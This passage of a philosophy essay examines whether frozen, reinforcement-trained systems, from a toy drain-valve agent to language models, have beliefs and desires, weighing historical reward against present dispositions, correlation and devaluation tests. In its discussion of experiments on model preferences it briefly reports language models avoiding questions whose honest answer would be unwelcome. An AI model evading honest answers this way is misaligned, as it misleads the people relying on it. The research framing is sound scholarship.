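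According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. First, the agent must use the state in practical reasoning, so that its way of choosing actions is answerable to whether those actions serve its objectives. A language model's training gave it the function of predicting text, and whether it also acquired the function of choosing actions in this way is an open empirical question. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them cohere. In people, these processes include a common reward signal behind all their desires, and frustration when two desires conflict. The Smallville characters fail this condition because their designers wrote their goals and the characters don't revise those goals, although they do reflect on their memories.

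Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Quinn's case, in connection with wellbeing, and take up Chris Heathwood's distinction between a bare disposition to act and genuine attraction. On one version of this distinction, an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if it arrived at the action by reasoning from its basic goals. This would exclude drug addiction and rote habit, but could include a language agent that plans a party. One question in the slides is whether Butlin's second condition has independent support or only serves to get the verdict Butlin wants. One could reasonably ask the same about genuine attraction, which happens to include language agents.

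The question for success semantics is whether a compulsion can give content to a belief, and neither side addresses it. The conference abstract *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many philosophers want a class of genuine desires because they don't think satisfying a compulsion makes anyone's life go better. They can still count the compulsion as a desire of some kind. Radioman's compulsion is enough to give content to a belief. When he sees a radio, believes it is off and reaches for the switch, his action succeeds if the radio was off. It would be odd to say that this belief has no truth condition until he sees some value in radios.

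If the radio has no power, we can expect Radioman to look for the plug, and if someone hides the switch, he may search for it. Both actions make sense if the outcome he is after is a radio that is on. The valve agent makes the same movement every time, so we can't identify an outcome by finding what different movements have in common.

### The trainer and the model together

On Schroeder's theory, the valve agent has no desire because the gauge and the reward program are outside it. But perhaps the desire belongs to the whole arrangement, since the three together detect a full tank and learn from it. The areas of the rat's brain that release dopamine are likewise separate from its auditory cortex, yet we say that the rat learned, not that one part of its brain trained another.

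A critic might object that any desire here belongs to the engineers, who don't want the tank to overflow. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a relevant test, which the *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* slides call the Reality Requirement. Something has no mental states of its own if each thing it does is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. A marionette fails the test because the puppeteer intends each movement. The valve agent passes because nobody has any view about whether it should open the drain at noon on Tuesday. Passing isn't enough to show that the agent has a desire, but it means we can't explain away its states simply by pointing to the engineers.

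The proposal has more trouble with belief. In success semantics, a belief and a desire must combine to produce an action, so they normally belong to the same agent. One person's wish for milk doesn't give content to a stranger's belief about a fridge. If the desire belongs to the trainer and model together, U must also be a belief of that larger system, even though U is located in the model.

When the engineers separate the trainer from the model, the larger system no longer exists. The model, which contains U, is deployed on the tank, and the trainer, which made some openings better than others, is gone. The engineers could also keep the trainer and copy the weights into a hundred valve agents. If the desire stayed with the trainer, none of the copies would have it, and their U states would have no content. If each copy inherited a belief from the larger system, U would get its content from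 a system the copy used to be part of. That is a version of the historical reading, which we could have adopted without saying that the trainer and the model ever shared a desire.

A language agent is different because the larger system that contains its goals stays intact after deployment. The language model may be frozen, but the file that mentions the party still affects what the character does. However, the sentence in that file means what it does because of how people use English. We can use it to determine what the character's actions are for only if we take that meaning as given.

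### How little will do

For a belief to have a truth condition, success semantics requires a standard that some outcomes meet and others don't. It doesn't require feelings, practical reasoning or a coherent set of desires. Meeting the standard must take more than making the movement, or opening the drain would always count as success. The standard must also help explain why the agent acts as it does. Otherwise, any passer-by who took an interest in the tank could supply the standard. To avoid Whyte's circle, we must be able to say what the standard is before we know what the agent believes.

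In training, the reward function meets all of these requirements. It depends on the water level, it explains through the update rule why the agent came to open the drain when U is on, and we can read it in the program without interpreting U. Calling it a desire stretches the word, but it can play the role of a desire in this theory. Ramsey required no more than this when he called the chicken's behaviour useful.

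Such a thin notion has drawbacks. *Desire homuncularism* compares AlphaGo's goals to a thermostat's and suggests that this is why we don't think the program cares about winning. If goals this thin can give states content, then many simple devices may have states that are true or false. This content is also coarser than the content of a person's beliefs. We could leave freshness out of the belief about the milk by comparing two people's desires, but we can't make such a comparison for the valve agent because it has only one standard of success.

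The reward function sets a standard for the valve agent only because the update rule connected it to the agent's behavior. Freezing removes that connection but leaves the weight θ that resulted from it.

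## Whether present dispositions can replace the missing reward

Even without a reward, the frozen valve agent tends to open the drain when U comes on. On the dispositional reading, a fact of this kind is enough for the agent to have a desire. This reading has two versions. On the *present-tendency version*, the agent desires whatever it is now disposed to bring about. On the *resumed-training version*, it desires whatever would reinforce its behaviour if someone switched training back on.

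### What the agent tends to do now

The present-tendency version uses Stalnaker's definition of desire as a disposition to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Stalnaker's matching definition of belief, on which to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Neither definition includes a condition about learning or how the agent acquired its dispositions.

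This works well in the cases that caused trouble for Whyte's reinforcement clause. The hungry person who took the drug still wants food, and U keeps its meaning when the engineers freeze the agent. The definitions also fit how we ordinarily find out what people want, since we watch what they do and rarely know what reinforced it.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them. On this view, a frozen model could have both even if it no longer receives any reward.

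### What would reinforce it if training resumed

The resumed-training version is closer to Whyte's own account, and it also copes with the drug, which wears off.

For the valve agent, however, the answer depends on who does the training. Suppose θ is 0.88, where two rewarded openings left it, and U comes on with the tank full. If the original engineers reconnect their gauge and program, opening the drain earns 1, which raises θ to 1.17 and the probability of opening next time from 0.71 to 0.76. If instead a fire station has bought the agent and wants its full tanks to stay full, its program gives a reward of 1 for shutting the drain when the tank is full. Opening the drain then earns nothing, and shutting it lowers θ to 0.17 and the probability of opening to 0.54.

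Nothing in the valve agent favours either trainer. The update rule multiplies each step by r no matter how the program computed r, so the agent is equally ready to learn from any outcome, and the trainer determines which outcomes would reinforce it. A hungry bird is different because facts about the bird itself determine that food would reinforce it and gravel would not.

If we choose the trainer who is most likely to turn up, U might change its meaning when the fire station signs the contract, although nobody has touched the agent. Choosing the original program instead gives a sensible answer, but only because that program trained the agent in the past, which is what the historical reading appeals to.

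The resumed-training version does better when the model itself would supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention as an alternative to human ratings, an AI system rates the outputs. If a frozen language model would rate its own outputs when training resumed, the reward would depend partly on its present weights. It would also depend on the developer's rating instructions, so we would still be partly describing the trainer.

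### Blocked and removed dispositions

A defender might reply that freezing only blocks a disposition the agent still has. Things often have dispositions they can't show. If the engineers weld the drain shut, the agent is still disposed to open it, because it would do so if they removed the weld. But if they cut the wire between U and the drain, the agent loses the disposition, and the engineers would have to add something to restore it.

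By this standard, setting the learning rate to 0 only blocks learning, whereas ordinary deployment removes it. To restore learning, the engineers would have to write a reward program, and they could write any program they liked.

Language models can have blocked dispositions too. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish states that last only while some text is in the model's context from states that sit in its weights. They propose starting a new conversation to tell the two apart. For example, an instruction to play a rude character might block a model's tendency to be polite. The politeness would return in a new conversation, but not if further training had made the model rude. This distinction helps the present-tendency version, because freezing leaves tendencies to act in place. It doesn't help the resumed-training version,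 which needs a readiness to learn from one outcome rather than another.

### One behaviour, two interpretations

We have been assuming that the valve agent wants the drain open when the tank is full and shut when it isn't, and that U means the tank is full. We could instead assume that the agent wants the drain shut when the tank is full and open when it isn't, and that U means the tank is *not* full.

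| | Match interpretation | Mismatch interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | Drain open only when the tank is full | Drain open only when the tank is not full |
| U on | Means "full", so the agent opens the drain | Means "not full", so the agent opens the drain |
| U off | Means "not full", so the agent shuts the drain | Means "full", so the agent shuts the drain |
| A full tank turns U on | True belief, satisfied desire | False belief, frustrated desire |
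| A splash turns U on | False belief, frustrated desire | True belief, satisfied desire |

The two interpretations predict the same movements in every situation, and both fit success semantics. Let D be the set of combinations of water level and drain position that would satisfy the agent's desire, and let B be the set of water levels at which U, when on, is true. Success semantics requires, for every water level w:

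(w, open) ∈ D if and only if w ∈ B

If we replace D with all the combinations not in D, and B with all the water levels not in B, each side of the statement switches between true and false, so the "if and only if" still holds.

On the mismatch interpretation, the agent is very unlucky. If the tank is full on 90 of every 100 occasions when U comes on, the agent is wrong those 90 times and doesn't get what it wants. But Stalnaker's definitions allow this, because they are about what would satisfy the agent's desires *if* its beliefs were true. A second sensor wouldn't rule out this interpretation, because we could reverse the meaning of its states too. This is the same circle as in Whyte's two principles, but the agent is simple enough that we can write out both solutions.

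Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have a related problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from what an agent does. They explain that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and that it can observe the full state of its environment. The second assumption settles in advance what the agent believes. For the valve agent, it would amount to assuming that U means "full".

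Past reward decides between the competing interpretations, because the program gave 1 for matches and 0 for mismatches regardless of what U means. If past reward makes the agent's desire a desire for a match, opening the drain succeeds only when the tank is full, so U means that the tank is full. If the program had rewarded mismatches instead, an agent with the same sensor would have learned to shut the drain when U came on.

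### Whether correlation is enough

We may not need reward to reject the mismatch interpretation. U comes on mostly when the tank is full, which seems a good reason to say it means "full". Many philosophers have explained representation in terms of information. Goldstein and Levinstein report Dretske's view that a state carries the information that P if the probability of P given that state is 1, under suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state makes P more probable.

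Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, and the researchers didn't need to know what the network wanted, if it wanted anything, to train them.

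Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also recommend looking inside the model. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal representation that is accurate, coherent and uniform, and that the model uses in deciding what to output. The accuracy requirement counts heavily against the mismatch interpretation, on which U is wrong nine times out of ten.

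Correlation breaks this tie but leaves another. When U comes on, the tank is full 90 times in 100, but the sensor is wet every time. If U means whatever it correlates with best, it means that the sensor is wet, and a splash no longer causes a mistake. If we also attribute to the agent a desire for the drain to be open whenever the sensor is wet, this interpretation again predicts everything the agent does. The past reward rules this interpretation out, because opening the drain after a splash earned no reward. Correlation can show that U is about high water rather than low water, but we need something else to explain why the agent is wrong about a splash.

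Correlation and past reward can also conflict. Suppose the engineers rewarded another agent for mismatches, using a sensor that turned U on when the tank was *not* full. That agent would also learn to open the drain when U came on. On the day of deployment, the engineers replaced its sensor with one at the rim. The agent could now have the same weights and wiring as the original. Its U correlates with a full tank, but past reward still makes U mean "not full". The new sensor seems to be misleading the agent for at least the first few days, though this would be harder to believe after ten years.

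### The devaluation test

Reward and correlation both involve facts beyond what the agent is disposed to do. Animal psychologists, however, can find out from an animal's present behaviour which outcome an action is for. They lower the value of an outcome and see whether the animal still performs the action.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the experimenters created the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which made the rats ill.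 When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding the food in this test was important because the rats could otherwise have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was bad.

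An animal that goes on pressing is acting from habit. The lever or the cage triggers the response, whether or not the animal still wants the reward. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reviews experiments on how habits form. Rats that could press freely for long periods formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When pressing paid off only during a 30-second tone, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054. Habits developed when pellets were predictable, with at least one during every tone, but not when only half the tones brought any. Bouton also argues that a habit inhibits goal-directed control without erasing it, because a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore it. Goal-directed control in these rats is therefore a good example of a blocked disposition.

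The frozen valve agent would fail the devaluation test, because it would go on draining full tanks even if the engineers decided that doing so was now worthless. But it would also have failed before deployment if they had tested it with the updates paused, since it has never had a state that represents the outcome of opening the drain. Its behaviour was therefore already a habit before it was frozen.

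Other frozen systems could pass the test. Researchers often formalise goal-directed control as *model-based*, in which the system works out where its actions lead, and habit as *model-free*. *Predictive representations* (2024) adds that a successor representation, which stores what usually follows each state separately from the states' values, could also explain the results of the early devaluation studies. Passing the test would therefore show that a system's action depends on the value of an outcome, but not that the system plans ahead.

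It is harder to see how to devalue an outcome for a frozen model. Rats may need to learn the new value by experience, and a frozen model can't store such a lesson in its weights. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier studies in which thirsty rats fell ill once after earning sucrose, and pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Robert Rescorla found an effect without this second taste, perhaps because the actions in his experiments came closer to the delivery of the food.

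Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the devaluation test for AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, then devalue the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They would then test both copies without feedback. If the weights are frozen, the silent method would work only if the agent could read a record of its rewards, so telling the agent is more practical.

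A copy might keep responding for the worthless outcome because its habit was too strong or because it had a poor record of which response earned what. Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone reveals little about the cause, since an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. To distinguish the two explanations, they would silence the internal pathway from cue to response. This should make the agent sensitive to the outcome's value again if a habit was the cause, but not if its record was poor.

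A frozen model that passed would give the present-tendency version much of what it needs, because we could identify an outcome the model cares about without consulting its training. But we can change the value of food to a rat by making the rat ill, without knowing what it believes, whereas if we tell a language model that an outcome is worthless, we have to assume that it understands the sentence, and therefore that some of its states already have content.

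### How stable language models are

Language models can do much more than open a drain, so their behaviour may leave less room for rival interpretations. Goldstein and Levinstein treat the models' record in games as suggestive evidence that they have desires. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. Coding agents divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails.

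On the other hand, users supply these agents' goals, and a slight change in a prompt can change their behaviour greatly. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires, or perhaps all the outputs serve one stable desire, such as pleasing the user. They conclude that the question is "genuinely open". The appeal to pleasing the user needs independent support, because almost any output could count as an attempt to please someone if we could attribute to the model whatever beliefs about that person we liked.

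They also consider an argument, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's work, that frozen models can't have beliefs because believers must be able to change their minds in response to evidence. They reply that a frozen model can do this within a conversation, by learning from the text in its context.

More recent experiments have found some stable tendencies. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then begin or complete the one they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. In Arghal and colleagues' grid world, a language model did about equally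 well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid or swapped the start and the goal. Its different movements therefore led to a common outcome, which we could not find in the valve agent. But the model did not always pursue only the goal, since it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs when the grid contained one.

Other results are less favourable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. For delays of one to five years, several model families often changed their answer when the two options swapped order. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares five models in five deployment contexts. The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors.

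In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences like these motivate models. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and rankings derived from those choices predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

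On Stalnaker's definition, this looks like evidence that the models didn't want the outcomes they had ranked highly, but they may have wanted them and not believed that the sponsor would pay. Harmful outcomes did make their work worse, which is some evidence against this second explanation, though training may have taught them to respond badly to any mention of harm. So even for large models, it is hard to infer what they want from their behaviour without assuming something about what they believe.

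### What the model is used for

If the model's own dispositions aren't enough, its users might supply what is missing. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component's function is then whatever it does that helps the system do X. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

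One objection is that engineers don't know what the components of a neural network do, and so can't intend them to do it. The abstract's answer is a comparison with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because forming them was how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

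This gives a clear answer for the frozen valve agent. Its owners use it to drain full tanks, and U contributes by carrying the information that the tank is full. So U means "full", and a splash makes it misrepresent the tank. This requires no past reward. The abstract's main argument for preferring this to a historical theory is that people who study the insides of AI models want to predict failures and make the models more useful. These concerns are "largely ahistorical" because they are about how a model performs its current task, not what training once favoured.

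But this content seems to be borrowed from the users. Suppose a café puts a copy of the valve agent beside a fountain to drain some water whenever the fountain splashes. U would mean "splash" in the café and "full" on the tank, though the two copies are identical. In a copy that kept working after its users abandoned it, U would have no content. The desires involved also belong to the owners, not to the agent that is supposed to have the belief. Deployment functions may well explain what engineers mean when they say that part of a network represents something, but a thermometer can give a wrong reading without believing anything, so this is not enough to give the network a belief of its own.

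Current use also doesn't account for everything that researchers want to explain. Suppose the models Wang and colleagues tested avoid unwelcome truths because they have a component that detects such truths. Nobody deploys a chatbot to avoid answering questions, so it is unclear what function this component could have in deployment. Yet anyone trying to predict the chatbot's failures would want to know what the component represents. Past reward might explain its function better, if people gave honest but unwelcome answers lower scores in training. But past reward probably would not explain the same models' reluctance to do real estate work, which Wang and colleagues point out has no obvious source in training.

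## How past reward could fix present truth conditions

Facts about past reward have already settled two questions about the valve agent that its present behaviour left open. They ruled out the interpretation on which the agent wants full tanks to stay full, and they explained why U is wrong about a splash. The historical reading turns this into a general rule:

> Suppose that, in training, doing action A in state S earned reward when P held and not otherwise. If S is disposed to cause A in the frozen model because of that history, then S has truth condition P.

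For the valve agent, S is U being on, A is opening the drain, and P is that the tank is full. Suppose that a week after deployment a splash turns U on when the tank is half empty. The drain opens, and this opening gets no score because the gauge and the program are gone. But U still tends to open the drain because such openings scored 1 when the tank was full and 0 when it wasn't. So U has the truth condition that the tank is full, and on this occasion U is false.

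U keeps this truth condition whatever the agent does later. If the engineers froze θ at 0.88, the agent will still shut the drain about 29% of the time when U is on. When it does so with a full tank, U is true, even though shutting the drain in that situation earned no reward in training.

The word "because" is essential to the formula. Suppose an engineer skips training and sets a new agent's weight to 0.88 by hand. The new agent will behave exactly like the trained one, but the formula gives its U no truth condition, because no reward explains what U does. If the engineer copies the weight from the trained agent, the copy has that weight because of the rewards the first agent earned. The formula should count the training of whichever agent the weights came from, because otherwise it would exclude most deployed models.

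Imitation is a harder case. The engineers could train a new agent to copy the old one by giving it the correct answer, "open", whenever U is on. Past rewards still partly explain why the new agent opens the drain, because they explain what the old one did. But the water played no part in the new agent's own learning. Butlin argues that mimics of this kind are not agents, because the usefulness of an output explains their behaviour only through the origin of their training data. The formula leaves open whether the mimic has content. Someone who accepts the historical reading could deny that it does on the same grounds, or could hold that it inherits content from the old agent.

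### The argument from past to present

The case for the formula has four premises:

- Facts about a thing's past can fix properties that it has now.
- Reward left a lasting cause in the weights.
- That cause explains why S now produces A.
- If S produces A because A earned reward in S when P held and not otherwise, then S is true only if P holds.

Banknotes illustrate the first premise. A note is genuine because a central bank issued it, and a perfect forgery is not genuine even if no test could tell the two apart. A mark in the mud is someone's footprint because their foot made it, and it remains their footprint after they leave. So a thing can have a property even when what fixed that property is no longer present.

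But what a banknote can buy depends on the present. If the bank withdraws a series of notes, shops will no longer take them, even though they are still genuine. The first premise therefore shows only that a truth condition *could* depend on the past, and someone who thinks content is more like purchasing power can accept that premise.

The second premise is plainly true of the valve agent, whose rewards raised θ from 0 to 0.88. It also seems true of some animals. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that draws in its gill when something touches its siphon. When researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron came to produce a stronger withdrawal, while another sensory neuron that they had not paired with the shock did not. The change was in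 the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron, which is roughly where θ sits in the valve agent. (The shock came regardless of what the slug did, so this was not reward for an action.)

However, a weight's value does not show how it arose. Two rewarded openings give 0.88, but many longer series of openings and shuttings could give the same value, or an engineer could set it by hand. If later rewards had brought θ back to 0, the first two would have left no lasting cause. On the historical reading, we therefore need to know about the training as well as the weights to find out what U means.

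### Triggers and connections

The third premise relies on Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off a piece of behaviour. A *structuring cause* explains why the system is arranged so that this trigger has this effect. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

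Lockery and Stich give a stranger example. On a warm afternoon, a friend's garage door opens. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. We might understand all this and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps it was meant to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

In Dretske's account, learning can answer this second kind of question for animals. Butlin breaks the account into three conditions, using the bird that learns to eat red pellets:

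1. The bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets.
2. It learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

The sight of a red pellet triggers a peck, but earlier meals explain why the bird pecks at that sight instead of flying away. If the internal state the bird enters on seeing a pellet had instead occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have been rewarded, and the bird would not have learned to do it. According to Dretske, this learning gives the state the function of indicating red pellets, and that function makes it a representation of them.

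We can check the third condition for the valve agent with the average change in θ per trial, (2q − 1) · p · (1 − p), where q is how often the tank is full when U is on. At the start of training, p is 0.50. If q is 0.9, the average change is 0.2, so the agent learns to open the drain. If q is 0.5, the average change is 0, and if q is 0.1, it is −0.2 and the agent learns to shut the drain. So U now opens the drain partly because of its correlation with a full tank and partly because of the reward program.

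The first three premises don't entail the fourth, which does most of the work. It takes the standard by which training sorted good openings from bad ones and applies it to openings that happen later. The fire station that bought the valve agent would apply a different standard. In favour of the fourth premise, the old standard explains why the agent opens drains at all, whereas the fire station's explains nothing about it. The premise also keeps to the idea behind success semantics, since P is what made the action succeed while there was still something to count as success. (Finding the right P is a further problem: Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, asks whether a rat trained to press a bar when a light is on represents the light or the fact that pressing will bring food.)

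### Whether a frozen system still acts

A frozen model's beliefs can make its actions succeed only if it acts. If agency is the capacity to learn to behave in the right way, a system is already an agent before training begins and stops being one when engineers freeze it. Butlin instead ties agency to how a system's outputs came about. On this view, a system gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after engineers freeze it.

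Butlin gives two reasons for this view. First, an agent's activity can go well or badly, and a history of learning can supply the standard for which it is. Second, we are interested in agents because they act, and not everything an agent does is an action, so we need a theory of action anyway and may as well start from it.

Butlin argues against looking for the right cause in the moment of action, for example in the agent's reasoning, rather than in its history. Doing so would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet, which labels images, from DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the score, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. The difference is that DQN's training depended on what its moves led to.

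(The valve agent falls somewhat short of Butlin's standard anyway, but we can ask whether freezing matters without deciding whether it was an agent to begin with.)

There is also a case for requiring a capacity to learn. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents need control over what they do and must acquire it by learning. The main example is a simple program that tries to block an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, and the program earns a reward if it moves the same way as the attacker. At first it moves at random. After 250 rounds, one version was blocking more than 90% of attacks. The arrows then switched meanings, and its success rate fell below 10% but recovered with more training. A program with the original responses wired in would have blocked every attack for 250 rounds and none after the switch.

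This point concerns only history, so a frozen model could satisfy it. But Räz adds that the mechanism behind an agent's actions must be able to change as the agent interacts with its environment. Taken literally, this excludes frozen models, but Räz's reason for adding it is less clearly a reason to exclude them. It comes from the example of a program whose designers anticipated the reversal and stored a response for every possible series of events. According to Räz, this program lacks control because its designers determined everything it does. Nobody determined a trained model's responses in this way, even if they can no longer change.

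*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reaches a firmer conclusion, that a policy learned by reinforcement is generally not an agent once it is frozen, although the training process that produced it is. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would do the same thing if someone changed the heater to cool the room.

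This is a serious point against calling the frozen valve agent an agent. If someone rewired the drain so that the signal that used to open it now shut it, the agent would go on sending the same signal whenever U came on, so it is hard to think of the agent as trying to empty the tank.

Some models adapt even though their weights are frozen. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a numerical score after each response, then asked again with all the earlier responses and scores in the prompt. The responses improved as this record grew, even when the same model produced the scores. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes such a policy as π_θ(· | q, C_t), where q is the task and C_t is the record of earlier attempts and their scores. The policy changes as C_t grows, although the weights θ stay fixed. According to the paper's subtitle, this is closer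 to learning from examples in a prompt than to reinforcement learning. If so, the model may be imitating its better attempts without working out what made them better. Either way, the scores do not change the weights, so they do not count as further reward in the historical formula.

The formula probably doesn't require agency in Kenton and colleagues' demanding sense. Suppose Räz's engineers had frozen the blocking program just before the arrows reversed. After the reversal, it would see an arrow pointing right and move right, while the attacker went left. We naturally say that the program takes the arrow to mean what it used to mean, and is now wrong. On the historical reading this is literally true, because moving right in response to that arrow earned reward when the attacker was about to go right. If the program's states had lost their content when it lost the ability to learn, it would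 still fail to block the attacker, but it wouldn't be mistaken about anything. Kenton and colleagues also think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which fits the idea that training supplies the standard of success.

### Whether the history makes any difference

The trained valve agent and the one with the typed-in weight behave identically. If U has a truth condition in one and not in the other, having a truth condition seems to make no difference to what happens. Dretske considers this kind of worry in a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*. He asks whether the fact that our states are beliefs and desires might be as irrelevant to what we do as the fact that a brick came from Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

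One reply uses the distinction between triggers and connections. *Naturalising Agent Causation* argues that an organism's physical state at an instant can't explain its behaviour on its own, because we also need to know why the organism has the structure that makes it respond as it does. This seems right, but the paper also holds that neural patterns have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the organism. Nothing like this is true of the valve agent, whose θ would open the drain just as well if U meant nothing.

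Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that appealing to structuring causes does not help either. A state already causes the behaviour by the time it acquires its content, so the content cannot explain why it does. The state's past correlation with something explains this instead. In the valve agent, U came to open the drain because it correlated with a full tank during training, and it has a truth condition as a result of this process.

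Ludwig also puts the objection in a more formal way. On a historical account, "U means that the tank is full" is short for something like "U opens the drain because it used to indicate a full tank". Now suppose we ask why U opens the drain and someone answers that it means the tank is full. Written out, the answer is:

> U opens the drain because U opens the drain because it used to indicate a full tank.

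This uses the fact that an explanation exists in place of the explanation itself. Defining content as past correlation alone would avoid the problem, but then almost everything would have content, including the rust on the tank, which would represent damp weather, because anything that has lasted for a while has correlated with something.

When Ludwig presented an earlier version of this argument, Dretske replied that content is still relevant because it points to the features that do the causing. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we wouldn't just mention those features.

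I think Ludwig is right that historical content does not cause the drain to open or cause the connection. This is a problem for Dretske, who wanted to show how what we believe can make a difference to what we do. But the historical reading of success semantics is meant only to specify when U is true. Being genuine doesn't help a banknote pay for a coffee, since a good forgery would have worked too, but that doesn't mean no notes are genuine.

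Content helps answer questions that we can't answer from θ and the wiring. If two valve agents leave the factory with the same sensor, but one opens the drain when U is on and the other shuts it, we can explain the difference by what each was rewarded for. Lockery and Stich make the same point about a rat that presses a lever when a light goes on and an identical twin that does not. Even a complete description of their circuits would not explain why the rats differ. Ludwig suggests that we could give the full history instead of talking about content, but that only shows that talk of content is a useful abbreviation. We also can't tell from the wiring that opening the drain after a splash is a *mistake*, because the circuit works perfectly on those occasions.

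Ludwig has a simpler argument that is harder to answer. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by their reasons, without worrying that they had no history of learning. So when we ordinarily ask for someone's reasons, we don't seem to be asking about their distant past. Butlin accepts the opposite conclusion in a similar case, that an exact replica of an adult human formed by chance would not at first be an agent.

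The formula does not strictly require us to follow Butlin. It gives one way for a state to have a truth condition and allows for others, so the five-minute-old person could have beliefs in some other way. But if that person's present organisation is enough for belief, we would want to know why a frozen language model's isn't. If the model's is also enough, we might not need past rewards to explain its beliefs.

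### Beliefs that no reward ever tested

Suppose a deployed language model reads in a maintenance file that building 6 got a new pump on 3 March. When asked whether the pump is still under warranty, the model works out that it is. It is natural to say the model believes the pump is new. But this pump never came up in training, so no answer about it earned a reward. The formula therefore gives the model's state no truth condition, and the same is true of nearly everything a model learns while in use.

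Ludwig raises a related problem for Dretske. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on my temperament and what else I believe and want. Having learned to connect the belief with one of these responses can't explain why the same belief later leads to another. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a general role rather than for a single movement. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this, because it responds to stimuli at the surface of the body, while the role depends on what the state and related states represent in the outside world.

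I think the best answer is that reward can shape a mechanism that many states share. Suppose we replace the valve agent's sensor with a float. The tank is a metre deep, and a unit V has an activity v proportional to the water's depth, so v is 0.4 at 40 cm. The agent opens the drain by the fraction w · v, where w is a weight. The program gives a reward of 1 if the drain opens by the right fraction for the true depth (40% at 40 cm, for example) and 0 otherwise. During training the water is always 20, 40 or 80 cm deep, and after trial and error w settles at 1.

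After deployment, the water stands at 60 cm for the first time. V takes the value 0.6, which it has never had before, and the drain opens by 60%. No reward ever followed this state. But the weight that produced the opening has its value because of the rewards at the other depths. We can therefore restate the formula for a whole family of states:

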